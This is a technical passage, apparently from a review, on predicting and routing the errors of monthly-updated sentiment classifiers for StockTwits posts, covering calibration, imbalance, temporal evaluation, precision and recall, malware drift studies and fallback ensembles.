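The detector can also be a language model that receives the text of the post and the classifier's answer. It doesn't need the classifier's internal vectors, and it may lose little accuracy without them. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that in mathematics, probes trained on a different model's vectors predicted a model's correctness about as well as probes trained on the model's own vectors. On factual questions, they did only slightly worse.

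Xiao and colleagues built their Generalized Correctness Model by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on the answer records of eight models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each record supplied about 10,000 training examples, each with a question, the name of the model that answered it, the full response and a label marking the response right or wrong. Qwen3-8B learned to reply "yes" or "no", and the probability it assigned to "yes" served as the score.

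The shared predictor was more accurate than separate predictors for all eight models, by 0.9 to 3.8 points, with the average gain of 2.22 points described earlier. On Qwen3-32B, whose answers it had never seen, it performed about as well as a predictor trained on those answers. Training on MMLU and TriviaQA together improved accuracy and ROC-AUC on both datasets.

Xiao and colleagues also used the record without fine-tuning. For each new example, they retrieved the five most similar past examples and put them, with their marks, into the prompt of an untuned model. This raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy in judging Gemma3-27B's answers from 80.7% to 83.3%, but did not help Qwen3-8B. Developers could update such a detector without retraining by adding new posts to the collection.

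The results support sharing one detector across the monthly versions of a classifier. Llama's and Gemma's records each helped to predict the other model's errors, and successive versions of one BERT are presumably more alike than those two models are. But each month also brings new posts, and on new questions the shared predictor's ranking degraded less than its probabilities did. Developers should therefore recalibrate a shared detector whenever they have new tags.

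The analogy does not extend to the source of the predictor's skill. A predictor that can answer an exam question correctly can use that answer to mark another model's. In the same study, Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama3-70B's answers with 84.4% accuracy, while Llama3-70B judged its own with 80.7%, probably because the Qwen model could answer more of the questions correctly. The right answer to an exam question also stays the same from month to month, whereas an investor's tag depends partly on the current mood of the market, about which a language model trained earlier has no information. If the model could infer the tags reliably, developers could use it as the classifier.

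A text-based detector makes it easy to supply missing information. Developers can add a sentence such as "The stock has fallen 12% this month" to the prompt and use the record to check whether that changes the risk of error. Scoring a typical month of 11,600 posts would take only about 24 minutes at the 0.125 seconds per example that Xiao and colleagues report.

### When few of the labels are errors

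In the invented example from the section on labelling, 60 of the 880 filtered posts (6.8%) have the label 1. A detector that never flags anything is therefore right 93.2% of the time, so accuracy is a poor guide during training, and the loss is a better one. A detector that gives every post a 6.8% risk has an average loss of about 0.25, so a trained detector has learned nothing useful unless its loss on held-out posts is clearly below that.

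Scarce errors also make training unsteady. At an error rate of 6.8%, about one in ten batches of 32 posts contains no errors. At 3.5%, roughly FinBERT's rate, about one in three contains none. Larger batches help. Drawing each batch with a fixed number of errors also helps, provided that developers correct for any change in the proportion of errors.

A common response to imbalance is to weight errors more heavily in the loss, or to repeat them until the two labels are equally common. Both methods multiply the odds of error that the detector learns. With 820 zeros and 60 ones, balancing uses a weight of r = 820/60, or about 13.7, which changes an ideal detector's scores as follows.

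| Actual risk of error | Score after balancing |
|---|---|
| 2% | 22% |
| 6.8% | 50% |
| 20% | 77% |
| 50% | 93% |

The order of the posts is the same in both columns. Flagging everything above 50% after balancing is the same as flagging everything above 6.8% without it, so developers can leave the labels alone and lower the threshold. Someone who takes the balanced scores at face value, though, will think the classifier is far less reliable than it is. To recover the actual risk q from a balanced score q′, developers can use

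q = q′ / (q′ + r(1 − q′)).

Real detectors are not ideal, but studies of medical prediction, where one class is also often rare, give similar results. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews the evidence on rebalancing, including SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. In logistic regression, rebalancing strongly overstated the probability of the rare class, did not improve ROC-AUC, and balanced the two kinds of mistake no better than moving the threshold did. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) re-examined published clinical prediction tasks and found that rebalancing often made the predicted probabilities less accurate. According to *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), a formula can correct the probabilities after developers discard examples of the common class, but not after SMOTE, because SMOTE also changes the distribution of examples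 within the rare class.

BERT misclassified fewer than a quarter of the posts that Guo and colleagues' detector flagged as likely errors. If the detector's scores had matched the actual risks and the threshold had been 50%, BERT should have misclassified at least half of them. Either the threshold was much lower or the scores overstated the risk, so it isn't safe to read the scores as probabilities.

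Even without rebalancing, the later-model filter makes the scores too low for incoming posts. Platt scaling can correct this by replacing q with 1/(1 + e^(−(αf + β))). The two numbers α and β should be fitted on recent, unfiltered posts that the detector hasn't trained on. One month's detector share in the StockTwits study, about 1,700 posts, would contain more than 200 errors, which is plenty for fitting two numbers.

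Platt scaling can correct the overall level and spread of the scores without changing the order of the posts. If errors that both models make get low scores, they will still rank low after calibration, and only a change in the training data or the inputs can raise their rank.

### Adapting the classifier itself

An alternative to a separate detector is to modify the classifier so that its own confidence becomes a better warning. Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *TrustLoRA*, did this for image classifiers with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices:

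z = (W + BA)v

Here v is the layer's input and z is its output. A W with 512 rows and 512 columns has 262,144 entries. Zhu and Zhang gave A four rows, filled it with random numbers and trained only B, which has 2,048 entries for a W of that size.

They trained one adapter for covariate shift and one for new classes. For covariate shift, they trained the network to classify images correctly and give similar probabilities for randomly altered copies of the same image. For new classes, they trained it to spread its probabilities evenly over all the classes when shown unrelated images. They then averaged the two adapters, added the result to the network and used ordinary softmax confidence as the score. Changing the proportions of the two adapters in the average makes the network better at one task and worse at the other, without retraining.

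The tests mixed corrupted images of familiar classes with images of new ones. With CIFAR-10 and mild corruption, ROC-AUC for separating correct answers from everything else rose from 0.895 to 0.937. The error rate on accepted images, averaged over all coverage levels, fell from 5.6% to 2.9%. Part of that fall probably comes from better classification of corrupted images. On the harder CIFAR-100, the advantage over simpler methods was small. With moderate corruption, fine-tuning the whole network jointly on both objectives gave a slightly lower average error rate but also a lower ROC-AUC.

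TrustLoRA uses no correctness labels, so developers can apply it before any later data arrive. It would do little about concept shift, the main problem in StockTwits, because training on altered copies assumes that the right label stays the same, and concept shift changes it. StockTwits also has no new classes. An adapter changes the classifier's answers too, so developers would have to run the adapted model on the stored posts to obtain a valid record.

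Developers could instead train an adapter on correctness labels, in a copy of the classifier used only as a detector. Liu and colleagues tried a similar design on successive versions of a language model. The adapter's ROC-AUC fell from 0.67 on the version it was trained on to 0.57 on the last version. The ROC-AUC of their separate network, which took the internal vectors as input, fell from 0.76 to 0.75. They attribute the adapter's larger drop to its dependence on particular weights, which change as training continues. If a detector has to work with every monthly model, this is a reason to keep it separate from the classifier.

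## Testing the detector on later data and unseen shifts

A detector has to work on posts that nobody has written yet, so developers should test it on posts from after its training period. Guo and colleagues did this for StockTwits, and their detector caught most of the errors in its test set. But that set was probably easier than the posts a classifier handles in use, and they did not compare the detector with simpler scores. Studies of question answering, language models and malware give a better idea of what such a test can show.

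### A test period after the training period

Guo and colleagues trained the detector on data from January 2014 to June 2015 and tested it on data from July 2015 to December 2016. They kept updating the sentiment classifier during the test period, so the test covered new models as well as new posts.

A random split would overstate the detector's performance. Suppose investors turn against a company in August, and July's model misclassifies hundreds of posts about it. If half of those posts land in the detector's training set, the detector can learn to flag the company's name and will then catch the other half. In use, it would have had no August posts to learn from. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) note in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* that cross-validation inflates scores on drifting data because its repeated splits ignore dates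 and so mix past and future samples. *TESSERACT* (2024), a framework for evaluating malware classifiers, treats this as one of two common biases, along with test sets that have an unrealistic ratio of malicious to harmless apps.

Developers also have to fix every other choice before the test period begins, including the threshold and the layer that supplies the detector's inputs. *DRIFT* (2026), which predicts a language model's factual errors, picks the best layer for each of its ordinary experiments but uses one fixed layer for tests on unfamiliar question sets. Choosing the layer on the target data would give the detector information it would not have in practice.

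The detector should be tested on natural changes in the data. Transcend, a system that sets aside apps a malware classifier is likely to get wrong, was first tested on drift simulated by joining two separate collections of apps. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury et al., 2020) measured a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 697 between the training and test malware in that test. The average was 190 in the paper's own data, which follow Android apps over five years. Telling two collections apart is easier than noticing gradual change, so the original test probably overstated Transcend's performance.

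### Precision, recall and the base rate

For BERT, Guo and colleagues report that the detector flagged 86% of the errors, that 23% of the flagged posts were errors, and that 80% of the correctly classified posts went unflagged. They don't report the base rate (the share of test posts that BERT got wrong), but these three figures determine it. If the base rate is π, then

0.86π / (0.86π + 0.20(1 − π)) = 0.23,

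which gives a π of about 6.5%. For every 1,000 test posts, the counts are roughly as follows.

| | BERT wrong | BERT right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 187 | 243 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 748 | 757 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged posts that are errors, is 56/243 = 23%. Recall (or the detection rate), the share of errors that the detector flags, is 56/65 = 86%. The false-alarm rate, the share of correctly classified posts that the detector flags, is 187/935 = 20%. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the detector either correctly flags or correctly leaves unflagged, is (56 + 748)/1,000 = 80%.

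As in training, accuracy is a poor guide, because a detector that never flags anything would score 93.5% here. Guo and colleagues treat recall as the most important figure, but a detector that flags everything would score 100% on it. Recall therefore means little without the share flagged, which is 24% here.

The detector's precision is 23%, close to the maximum possible with this many flags. It flags 243 of the 1,000 posts, and only 65 posts are errors, so its precision could be at most 65/243 = 27%. Precision is low mainly because the threshold is low. A higher threshold would raise precision but let more errors through. The paper gives results for only one threshold.

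For FinBERT, recall was 0.91 and precision was 0.15. The same calculation gives a base rate of about 3.6% and a flagged share of 22%, and a detector that never flags would be right 96% of the time. FinBERT's detector caught a larger share of the errors than BERT's and had a slightly lower false-alarm rate, 19%. Its precision was lower because FinBERT made fewer errors. At FinBERT's base rate, BERT's detector would have had a precision of about 14%. Developers who compare precision between two months should first check whether the base rate has changed.

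### Whether the test posts passed the filter

These base rates are much lower than the classifiers' actual error rates. The F1 scores from the first part of the StockTwits study imply that BERT with continued training misclassified about 13% of the next month's posts, and FinBERT about 14%. BERT's next-month F1 was higher in the detector's test period than over the full three years (78.1 instead of 75.8), but this improvement is far too small to halve its error rate.

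The later-model filter probably explains this. Guo and colleagues describe the accuracy of 0.8 as a result "on the OOD dataset", their name for the data they built with this filter. They probably filtered the test posts the same way as the training posts.

No filter is applied in service, so the detector would also receive the posts that the filter removes. Of 1,000 incoming posts, BERT would get about 132 wrong. The filter would remove about 115 posts, including 75 errors, and leave 57 errors among the other 885. The detector catches about 49 of those 57. Its recall on all 132 errors could be as low as 37% if it flags none of the 75 removed errors, or as high as 94% if it flags them all. Its precision could be between 19% and 43%, depending on which of the removed posts it flags.

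The low end is plausible. Sheng and Lu tested a confidence score on MMLU-Pro, and it looked good with a similar filter but was not far above chance without it. Guo and colleagues could settle the question for StockTwits by running the same detector on every test post.

### Measures that cover every threshold

Precision and recall measure a detector's performance at one threshold, while two other measures describe how well it orders the posts regardless of threshold. The table below lists five invented posts from the lowest detector score to the highest.

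| Detector's score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's answer | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Coverage up to this post | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Risk up to this post | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 40% |

ROC-AUC (also written AUROC) is the chance that a random error gets a higher score than a random correct answer. Suppose a detector scores two errors and three correct answers, which make six pairs. If one error scores 0.9 and outranks all three correct answers, and the other scores 0.4 and outranks two, the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

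The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate on the posts the classifier answers (risk) against the share of posts it answers (coverage), starting with those the detector rates safest. If it answers the first three of the five posts, coverage is 60% and risk is one in three. The area under the curve is the average of the five risks, 19.7%. The best possible order would put both errors last, for an area of 13%, so this detector's excess area is 6.7 points. Herzog and colleagues prefer the excess area to ROC-AUC because it penalises an error more heavily if the detector rates it safe, since such an error stays among the accepted answers at nearly every threshold. Unlike ROC-AUC, the excess area still depends on the classifier's error rate.

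The BERT results give one point on its detector's risk–coverage curve. At 76% coverage, the risk is 9/757, or 1.2%, compared with 6.5% at full coverage. Averaging 0.86 and 0.80 gives a rough ROC-AUC estimate of 0.83 for BERT. The same estimate for FinBERT is 0.86. All of these figures apply to the filtered posts.

A good ROC-AUC does not guarantee a usable threshold. If a shift raises every score by the same amount, the order of the posts stays the same, but a fixed threshold flags far too many. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text that seemed strong by ROC-AUC on unfamiliar subject areas but, at a practical threshold, confidently labelled most of the human-written texts as machine-written. Developers should therefore report the recall, precision and flagged share for each later month at a threshold they set beforehand, along with the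 ROC-AUC.

### Questions from a domain absent from training

Researchers can't choose which market changes occur in a later test period, and these may resemble changes in the training period. To measure how well a detector works on a kind of input it wasn't trained on, they need to control its training data. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) reports the clearest test of this sort.

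They trained BERT to answer questions from SQuAD, where each answer is a phrase in a Wikipedia passage. They also tested it on five other sets of questions, some with passages from news articles or web snippets. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only between 18% and 48% in each of the other sets.

Their detector, which they call a calibrator, is a random forest (a vote among many decision trees). Its seven inputs are the length of the passage, the length of BERT's answer, and the five highest probabilities BERT gave to possible answers. In each experiment, they trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that BERT had not trained on and 1,600 questions from one of the other sets. They tested it on 4,000 new SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from a different set. The calibrator's training data therefore included BERT's errors outside SQuAD, but none from the other set used in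 the test. The five other sets allow 20 such pairings of a training set with a test set, and the table gives averages over all 20. It shows how many questions BERT could answer while getting 80% or 90% of those answers right.

| How the system decides which questions to answer | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
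| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and one other set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Best possible | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The last row follows from BERT's accuracy, which was about 60% on the mixed questions. A perfect detector would accept all the correct answers and then add wrong ones until they made up a fifth of the accepted answers, for a coverage of 60%/0.8 = 75%.

At 80% accuracy, the full calibrator gained 7.8 points over BERT's confidence, closing about 30% of the gap to the best possible result. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD gained about 5.4 of those points, and training on the other domain as well added 2.4. The additional gain was not due to more data, because Kamath and colleagues trained both calibrators on the same number of questions. Experience of one shift therefore helps modestly with another.

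Training on one set helped more with another when the two were alike. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use web snippets, and training on either one improved results on the other. NewsQA, the only other set not taken from Wikipedia, helped with both. No set helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. For StockTwits, this suggests that errors from one company's reversal may help predict errors from another's, but may help little when investors start writing a different kind of post.

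BERT's confidence predicted its errors poorly because the same confidence corresponded to different accuracy in different domains. At a probability of about 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere, so no single threshold suited both. When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from another set, the calibrator had almost no advantage. A monthly classifier may behave in the same way. If a change in the market makes it equally overconfident about every post, ranking the posts by confidence still works, and a trained detector adds little. The detector is more useful when the change affects only some posts, for example if investors have changed their minds about Tesla but not about Kellogg.

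The calibrator relied heavily on BERT's probabilities and the passage length. Without the probabilities, coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 24.6%, so the calibrator mostly corrected BERT's confidence. Without the passage length, coverage fell to 51.7%, lower than with SQuAD alone. Passage length differs a lot between the sets, so the calibrator probably used it partly as a sign of an unfamiliar domain. That cue would fail on unfamiliar questions with passages of ordinary length.

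Kamath and colleagues also trained the same random forest, on the same inputs, to predict whether a question came from outside SQuAD. When they used this outlier detector to decide which questions to answer, coverage at 80% accuracy was 37.9%, ten points lower than with BERT's confidence. The detector could not identify the unfamiliar questions that BERT would answer correctly.

Some of the calibrator's apparent mistakes came from errors in the answer key. In one pairing, with NewsQA for training and TriviaQA for testing, Kamath and colleagues read 100 answers that had been marked wrong but that the calibrator had rated as very safe. They judged 62 of them acceptable, either as valid alternatives or as slightly longer or shorter versions of the listed answer. Wrong tags on StockTwits would distort a detector's test results in the same way, so developers should read some of the errors it rated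 as safest before trying to improve it.

### Frozen detectors of language models' errors

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) later reported similar tests on larger models. Language models read eight noun-action pairs, then a block of irrelevant text, and had to recall the action paired with one of the nouns. The researchers trained a probe to read the right action from the model's internal vector. Their error score was high if the probe confidently disagreed with the model's answer and low if it confidently agreed. They then froze the probe and changed the inputs.

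Under the original conditions, the ROC-AUC of this score was on average 0.120 higher than that of the model's own confidence, across six models. With unseen nouns and actions, unseen irrelevant prose, or an unseen amount of irrelevant text, the average advantage was 0.100, and it was positive for every model. With two changes at once, the average advantage fell to about 0.07, and for one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, the score did worse than confidence, by 0.081 in one combination and 0.149 in the other. That model's advantage had been only 0.018 under the original conditions. Developers have little reason to expect a detector to help later if it barely beats confidence in its own training period.

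The comparison with confidence alone makes the probe look stronger than it is. In a larger comparison on 16 models without any shift, the score's advantage over predictive entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities, was only 0.025, and the margin of error included zero. The shifts were also mild in one respect, because the researchers changed the words and the clutter but never the rule that the right answer follows from the pairings in the prompt. This is covariate shift, so the results don't show how a frozen probe would perform under the concept shift in StockTwits.

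*DRIFT* tests transfer between four sets of factual questions. It trains a detector on one set and uses it to predict the errors of a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on the other three. *DRIFT* reports a ROC-AUC mostly between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector uses only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also uses the model's answer. The right answers to factual questions don't change from one set to another.

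*CorrectGuard* (2026) predicts the errors of security guardrails, models that screen the inputs or outputs of other AI systems. It tests each predictor on a dataset left out of training and compares it with always trusting the guardrail, which is equivalent to a detector that never flags. Predictors that used labelled examples in a language model's prompt were more accurate than this policy by 10 to 26 percentage points on average. On StockTwits, the detector was 13 points less accurate than the same policy. This difference doesn't show that the StockTwits detector was worse, because the gain can never exceed the classifier's error rate. A gain of 26 points is possible only if the guardrail is wrong on at least 26% of inputs, whereas BERT was wrong on 6.5% of the filtered posts, so no detector could have gained more than 6.5 points there.

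### Malware classifiers over several years

A classifier's errors can change in kind as well as in number, as they did in malware records, which are longer than those from StockTwits. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on Android apps from 2013 and 2014. On held-out months from those years, the best classifier missed 1.7% of malicious apps and raised false alarms on 2.7% of harmless ones. On apps from 2018 to 2025, it missed 64% of malicious apps but raised false alarms on only 1.3% of harmless ones. With equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, missed malware would make up 39% of the early errors and 98% of the later ones, so a detector trained on the early errors would have learned mostly about false alarms.

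Barbero and colleagues tried to catch such errors with a conformal score. For each new app, the score is the share of past apps in the predicted class that were at least as unusual for that class. They trained a classifier on apps from 2014, set the flagging thresholds on other apps from that year, and tested the classifier every month from 2015 to 2018. Across three versions of the system, the average F1 was between 0.44 and 0.48 without flagging, and between 0.76 and 0.95 on the apps that the conformal score left unflagged. Thresholds on the classifier's output probabilities raised F1 only from about 0.46 to 0.53 in two versions and lowered it slightly in the third.

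In two of the versions, F1 on the flagged apps was zero in every month, which shows only that the classifier had missed all of the flagged malware. Barbero and colleagues conclude that the classifier would have got every flagged app wrong, but F1 does not count harmless apps correctly labeled harmless, so it could still be zero if most of the flagged apps were of that kind.

Herzog and colleagues tested the same conformal scores and a dozen others on newer apps, with less encouraging results. They updated ten classifiers each month with 400 new labels and measured performance over 30 months, up to December 2024. If analysts had reviewed the 400 most uncertain apps each month, on average 11.7% of those that arrived, they would have found between 17% and 31% of the errors, depending on the score. They would have found 25% to 27% with the conformal scores and 11.7% by choosing apps at random.

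The scores also got worse over time, even though the classifiers were learning from new labels every month. For 13 of the 16 scores, the ROC-AUC for errors tended to fall over the test period. One of the best fell from 0.74 in the first six months to 0.62 in the last six. On an older collection of apps, one classifier's F1 rose steadily while its ROC-AUC for errors fell from 0.76 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Developers who monitor only the classifier's performance would miss this decline.

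Herzog and colleagues also show why F1 on the unflagged inputs is a poor measure of error detection. The 400 apps ranked most uncertain by softmax confidence contained 27% of the classifier's errors, compared with 17% when the same classifier's predictions were ranked by a score based on similar training apps. But when they withheld the flagged apps, F1 fell from 39 to 26 with softmax confidence and rose to 43 with the other score. Softmax confidence tends to flag borderline malware that the classifier has correctly detected. Withholding these detections lowers F1, while withholding correctly classified harmless apps has no effect on it. The thresholds also flagged different shares of apps, which makes the two F1 scores harder to compare.

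The flagged share was hard to control. At the start of each month, Herzog and colleagues reset the threshold so that it would have flagged an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. The target was 11.7% of arrivals, but the actual average ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%, so a team that plans for a fixed number of reviews could end up with twice as many.

All 16 scores measure confidence or familiarity, and none is trained on a record of a frozen model's later errors. A detector trained on such a record might do better on malware, but the kind of error the classifier makes would still change in the same way as it did for Haque and colleagues' classifier.

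### Baselines for a fair comparison

Guo and colleagues compare their complete method with two ways of retraining the classifier, but don't compare the detector with any other way of finding errors. The simplest comparison is with random flagging at the same rate, which we can calculate from the counts for BERT.

| On BERT's filtered test posts | Flagged | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
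| Never flag | 0% | 0% | – | 93.5% |
| Flag at random | 24% | 24% | 6.5% | 72% |
| Trained detector | 24% | 86% | 23% | 80% |
| Best possible with as many flags | 24% | 100% | 27% | 82% |

The detector finds about three and a half times as many errors as random flagging, so it has learned something. The table doesn't show whether it finds more errors than the classifier's own confidence would. Developers can test this by flagging the 24% of posts with the lowest softmax confidence and counting the errors among them. Confidence may do very well on filtered posts, because many of the errors there are probably borderline cases.

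A stronger measure of confidence also needs no record of errors. Kamath and colleagues ran BERT 30 times on each question, randomly disabling some of its units each time, and averaged the probabilities. This gave a coverage of 57.5% at 80% accuracy, slightly better than the trained calibrator's 56.1%, but took 30 times as much computation. A calibrator that also used the results of these runs reached 60.0%.

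The comparison should also include a distance score, such as the distance from a post's vector to those of past posts with the same predicted label. On its own, distance can be a very poor guide to errors. Shin and Kim tested many scores on photographs that were corrupted, unusual or in a different style. Averaged over 77 such tests, the distance to the nearest training images had a ROC-AUC between 0.49 and 0.68 on three networks, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for softmax confidence. Another distance score had a ROC-AUC of 0.81 on one network and 0.42 on another.

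Distance is more useful when combined with confidence, as in Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY. CANARY removes the directions in which the training images vary most, then uses the remaining directions to measure how far a new image is from correctly classified training images of the predicted class. Shin and Kim choose the weights of distance and confidence on ordinary validation images, so the method uses no data from the shift. On the same three networks, CANARY raised the average ROC-AUC by 0.001 to 0.009 over confidence alone, with the largest gain on the network whose confidence was least reliable.

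Those gains are small, but they require no later labels. A detector that needs 18 months of labelled posts should beat such a combination by enough to justify the work. It has the best chance of doing so on errors that CANARY's design prevents it from catching, where an input looks typical of the wrong class, such as a cheerful post about Tesla during a slump.

Every score should flag the same share of the same unfiltered posts from later months. Even then, small differences may be due to chance. The test portion of an average StockTwits month contains about 1,700 posts and roughly 230 of BERT's errors, so a recall of 86% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. With the filter, only about 100 errors remain and the margin is about 7 points. A sturdier check is to count how many of the 18 test months the detector finds more errors in than confidence does. If the two were equally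 good, the detector would come out ahead in 11 or more months about a quarter of the time, but almost never in 17.

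## Routing flagged inputs between the current model and a fallback

A flagged post still has to be classified, so flagging helps only if the fallback does better on flagged posts than the current model. In the StockTwits study, the fallback combines the latest monthly models, and using it raised F1 by less than a point. A better detector might not have helped much, because the detector's training labels mark errors that newer data would have prevented, while the fallback was trained only on older data.

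### The original router

In month t+1, the current model, M_t, answers the unflagged posts. For flagged ones, the system uses a weighted sum of the predictions of the last few models, including M_t. Guo and colleagues used three:

ŷ = α₀M_t(x) + α₁M_{t−1}(x) + α₂M_{t−2}(x) + ε

Here 1 stands for bullish, 0 stands for bearish and ε is an error term. Suppose the weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the models, from newest to oldest, give a post a 40%, 60% and 80% chance of being bullish. The weighted sum is 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.56, so the fallback classifies the post as bullish, while M_t alone would have classified it as bearish.

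Guo and colleagues fitted the weights on held-out posts from each month between April 2014 and June 2015. They ran the models of the three preceding months on each month's posts and regressed the tags on the three predictions. With about 26,000 posts and three weights, chance hardly affects the estimates. But they fitted the weights on posts in general and used them only on flagged ones, where M_t is less reliable, so the weights probably favour M_t too much.

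They call the fallback an autoregressive model, after the time-series method that predicts a quantity from its own recent values. It is a fixed-weight ensemble that replaces its oldest model each month, using the same three weights for every post and every month of the test, although they distinguish it from one because recent models get higher weights. A model's weight does change as it ages, since June's model gets α₀ in July, α₁ in August and α₂ in September. But the regression doesn't guarantee that newer models get higher weights, because the weights depend on how well each model predicted the tags in the fitting period.

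If the models supply 0-or-1 answers instead of probabilities, the exact weights matter even less. With three positive weights that sum to 1 and a cutoff of 0.5, the fallback always repeats one model's answer if that model's weight exceeds 0.5. If all three weights are below 0.5, the fallback is a majority vote, so it overrules M_t only when both older models disagree with M_t.

### End-to-end results

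The table shows average F1 from July 2015 to December 2016, with classifiers that Guo and colleagues updated by continued training.

| Classifier | Same month | Next month, current model only | Next month, with routing | Reduction in the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.13 | 78.07 | 78.70 | 31% |
| RoBERTa | 81.87 | 80.25 | 80.61 | 22% |
| FinBERT | 77.46 | 75.44 | 76.09 | 32% |

The paper's text gives a 26% smaller drop for RoBERTa, but its scores give 22%, since the drop went from 1.62 to 1.26.

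These percentages overstate the benefit. Guo and colleagues used the fallback only on next-month posts, so the same-month score could not change. Combining models might have raised that score too, and the gap between the months would then have shrunk less or not at all.

A gain of 0.63 points in average F1 corresponds to only three or four more posts classified correctly per 1,000, while BERT gets about 130 per 1,000 wrong. This estimate assumes that BERT's scores for each class were close to its three-year averages and that the corrections were split evenly between bullish and bearish posts. Average F1 could also rise this much with no gain in accuracy if, per 1,000 posts, the fallback correctly classified five or six more bearish posts and misclassified as many more bullish ones.

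The detector probably catches at least 49 errors per 1,000 incoming posts, by the estimate in the previous section, so finding errors was not the main obstacle. The fallback must have either corrected few of them or introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected.

Guo and colleagues compared their method with two ways of retraining the classifier. One masks the 250 words whose influence varies most from month to month. The other adds copies of posts, with an antonym replacing a word that seems to determine the label. Both did worse than Guo and colleagues' method and worse than no retraining, lowering next-month F1 by 0.95 to 3.42 points for all three classifiers.

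They did not compare routing with sending every post to the fallback, so the results don't show whether the detector contributed anything. If the three-model combination scored 78.70 or more on all of BERT's posts, the detector would add nothing to accuracy and would only save computation, because routing a quarter of the posts takes about 1.5 model runs per post instead of three. If the combination scored below 78.07 on all posts, the gain would depend entirely on the detector's choice of posts.

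The first possibility is realistic because combining models often helps even without a detector. Lai and colleagues trained a larger version of BERT with five random seeds and let the five models vote on three standard language tasks. Voting was 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate than using one model, although the data did not change over time.

### When routing pays

On a flagged post, the fallback can repair an error, spoil a right answer or leave the outcome unchanged. Routing raises accuracy only if it repairs more than it spoils. In the filtered test set, BERT's detector flagged 56 errors and 187 right answers per 1,000 posts. If the fallback repairs a share r of those errors and spoils a share s of those right answers, routing pays when

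56r > 187s, or s < 0.30r.

| Share of flagged errors repaired | Posts repaired | Largest share of false flags it can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 6% |
| 40% | 22 | 12% |
| 60% | 34 | 18% |
| 100% | 56 | 30% |

M_t is right on 187 of the 243 flagged posts (77%), and the fallback has to do better than that on the same posts. If it corrects 40% of M_t's 56 errors, it can get at most 12% of the false flags wrong, meaning the 187 posts that M_t classified correctly.

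When a smaller share of flagged posts are errors, the fallback can get fewer of the correctly classified ones wrong before it lowers accuracy. For FinBERT, only 15% of flagged posts were errors, so a fallback that corrects 40% of those errors can get at most 7% of the other flagged posts wrong. Without the later-model filter, a larger share of flagged posts may be errors, which would raise this limit. But a model trained on newer data also made those extra errors, so a combination of past models is unlikely to correct many of them.

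A small net change in accuracy can come from many changes in both directions. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) counts changes the same way for a model that answers questions about images and can also decline to answer. On 5,626 answerable questions, one method lost 62 right answers and corrected 41 wrong ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.37 percentage points. Developers of a router should count corrected and lost answers separately, since users may notice the lost ones.

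With two classes, routing affects accuracy only on posts where M_t and the fallback disagree, and on those posts exactly one of them is right. Routing therefore raises accuracy exactly when the fallback is right in more than half of the disagreements on flagged posts. At the break-even point for a 40% repair rate, the two disagree on about 45 of the 243 flagged posts, and routing the other 198 changes nothing. With three or more classes, they can also disagree and both be wrong, in which case routing leaves accuracy unchanged.

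A two-class system could reverse M_t's answer on flagged posts instead of using a fallback model. That would correct all 56 errors but make all 187 right answers wrong, so it raises accuracy only if most flagged posts are errors.

The current model and the fallback disagree too rarely for a quick test. At 45 disagreements per 1,000 posts, the test data from an average month of StockTwits posts contains about 80, so the percentage that the fallback gets right has a margin of error of about 11 points. To distinguish a fallback that is right 54% of the time from a coin toss, developers would need about 600 disagreements, which would take seven to eight months to collect. By then, the oldest results may no longer apply. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) develops a method for assessing a model when the amount of shift is unknown, and compares two models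 by applying the method to the difference between their errors.

### Comparing the two models' chances of being right

The detector estimates the risk that M_t is wrong, but the fallback may be just as likely to fail on the same post. The table compares two routing rules on three invented kinds of post. The first rule sends a post to the fallback whenever M_t's risk of error exceeds 20%, and the second does so whenever the fallback is more likely than M_t to be right.

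| Kind of post | Current model right | Fallback right | Rule based on risk | Rule based on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 50% | Route | Keep |
| B | 55% | 75% | Route | Route |
| C | 85% | 95% | Keep | Route |

The rule based on risk lowers accuracy on posts of kind A and misses an improvement on posts of kind C.

Researchers call this problem learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that a system makes the fewest errors if it defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the best possible classifier. The "expert" can be a person or another model. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the rule for two models that are already trained, with a cost c for using the second. Applied to the current model and its fallback, it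 is to route a post x if

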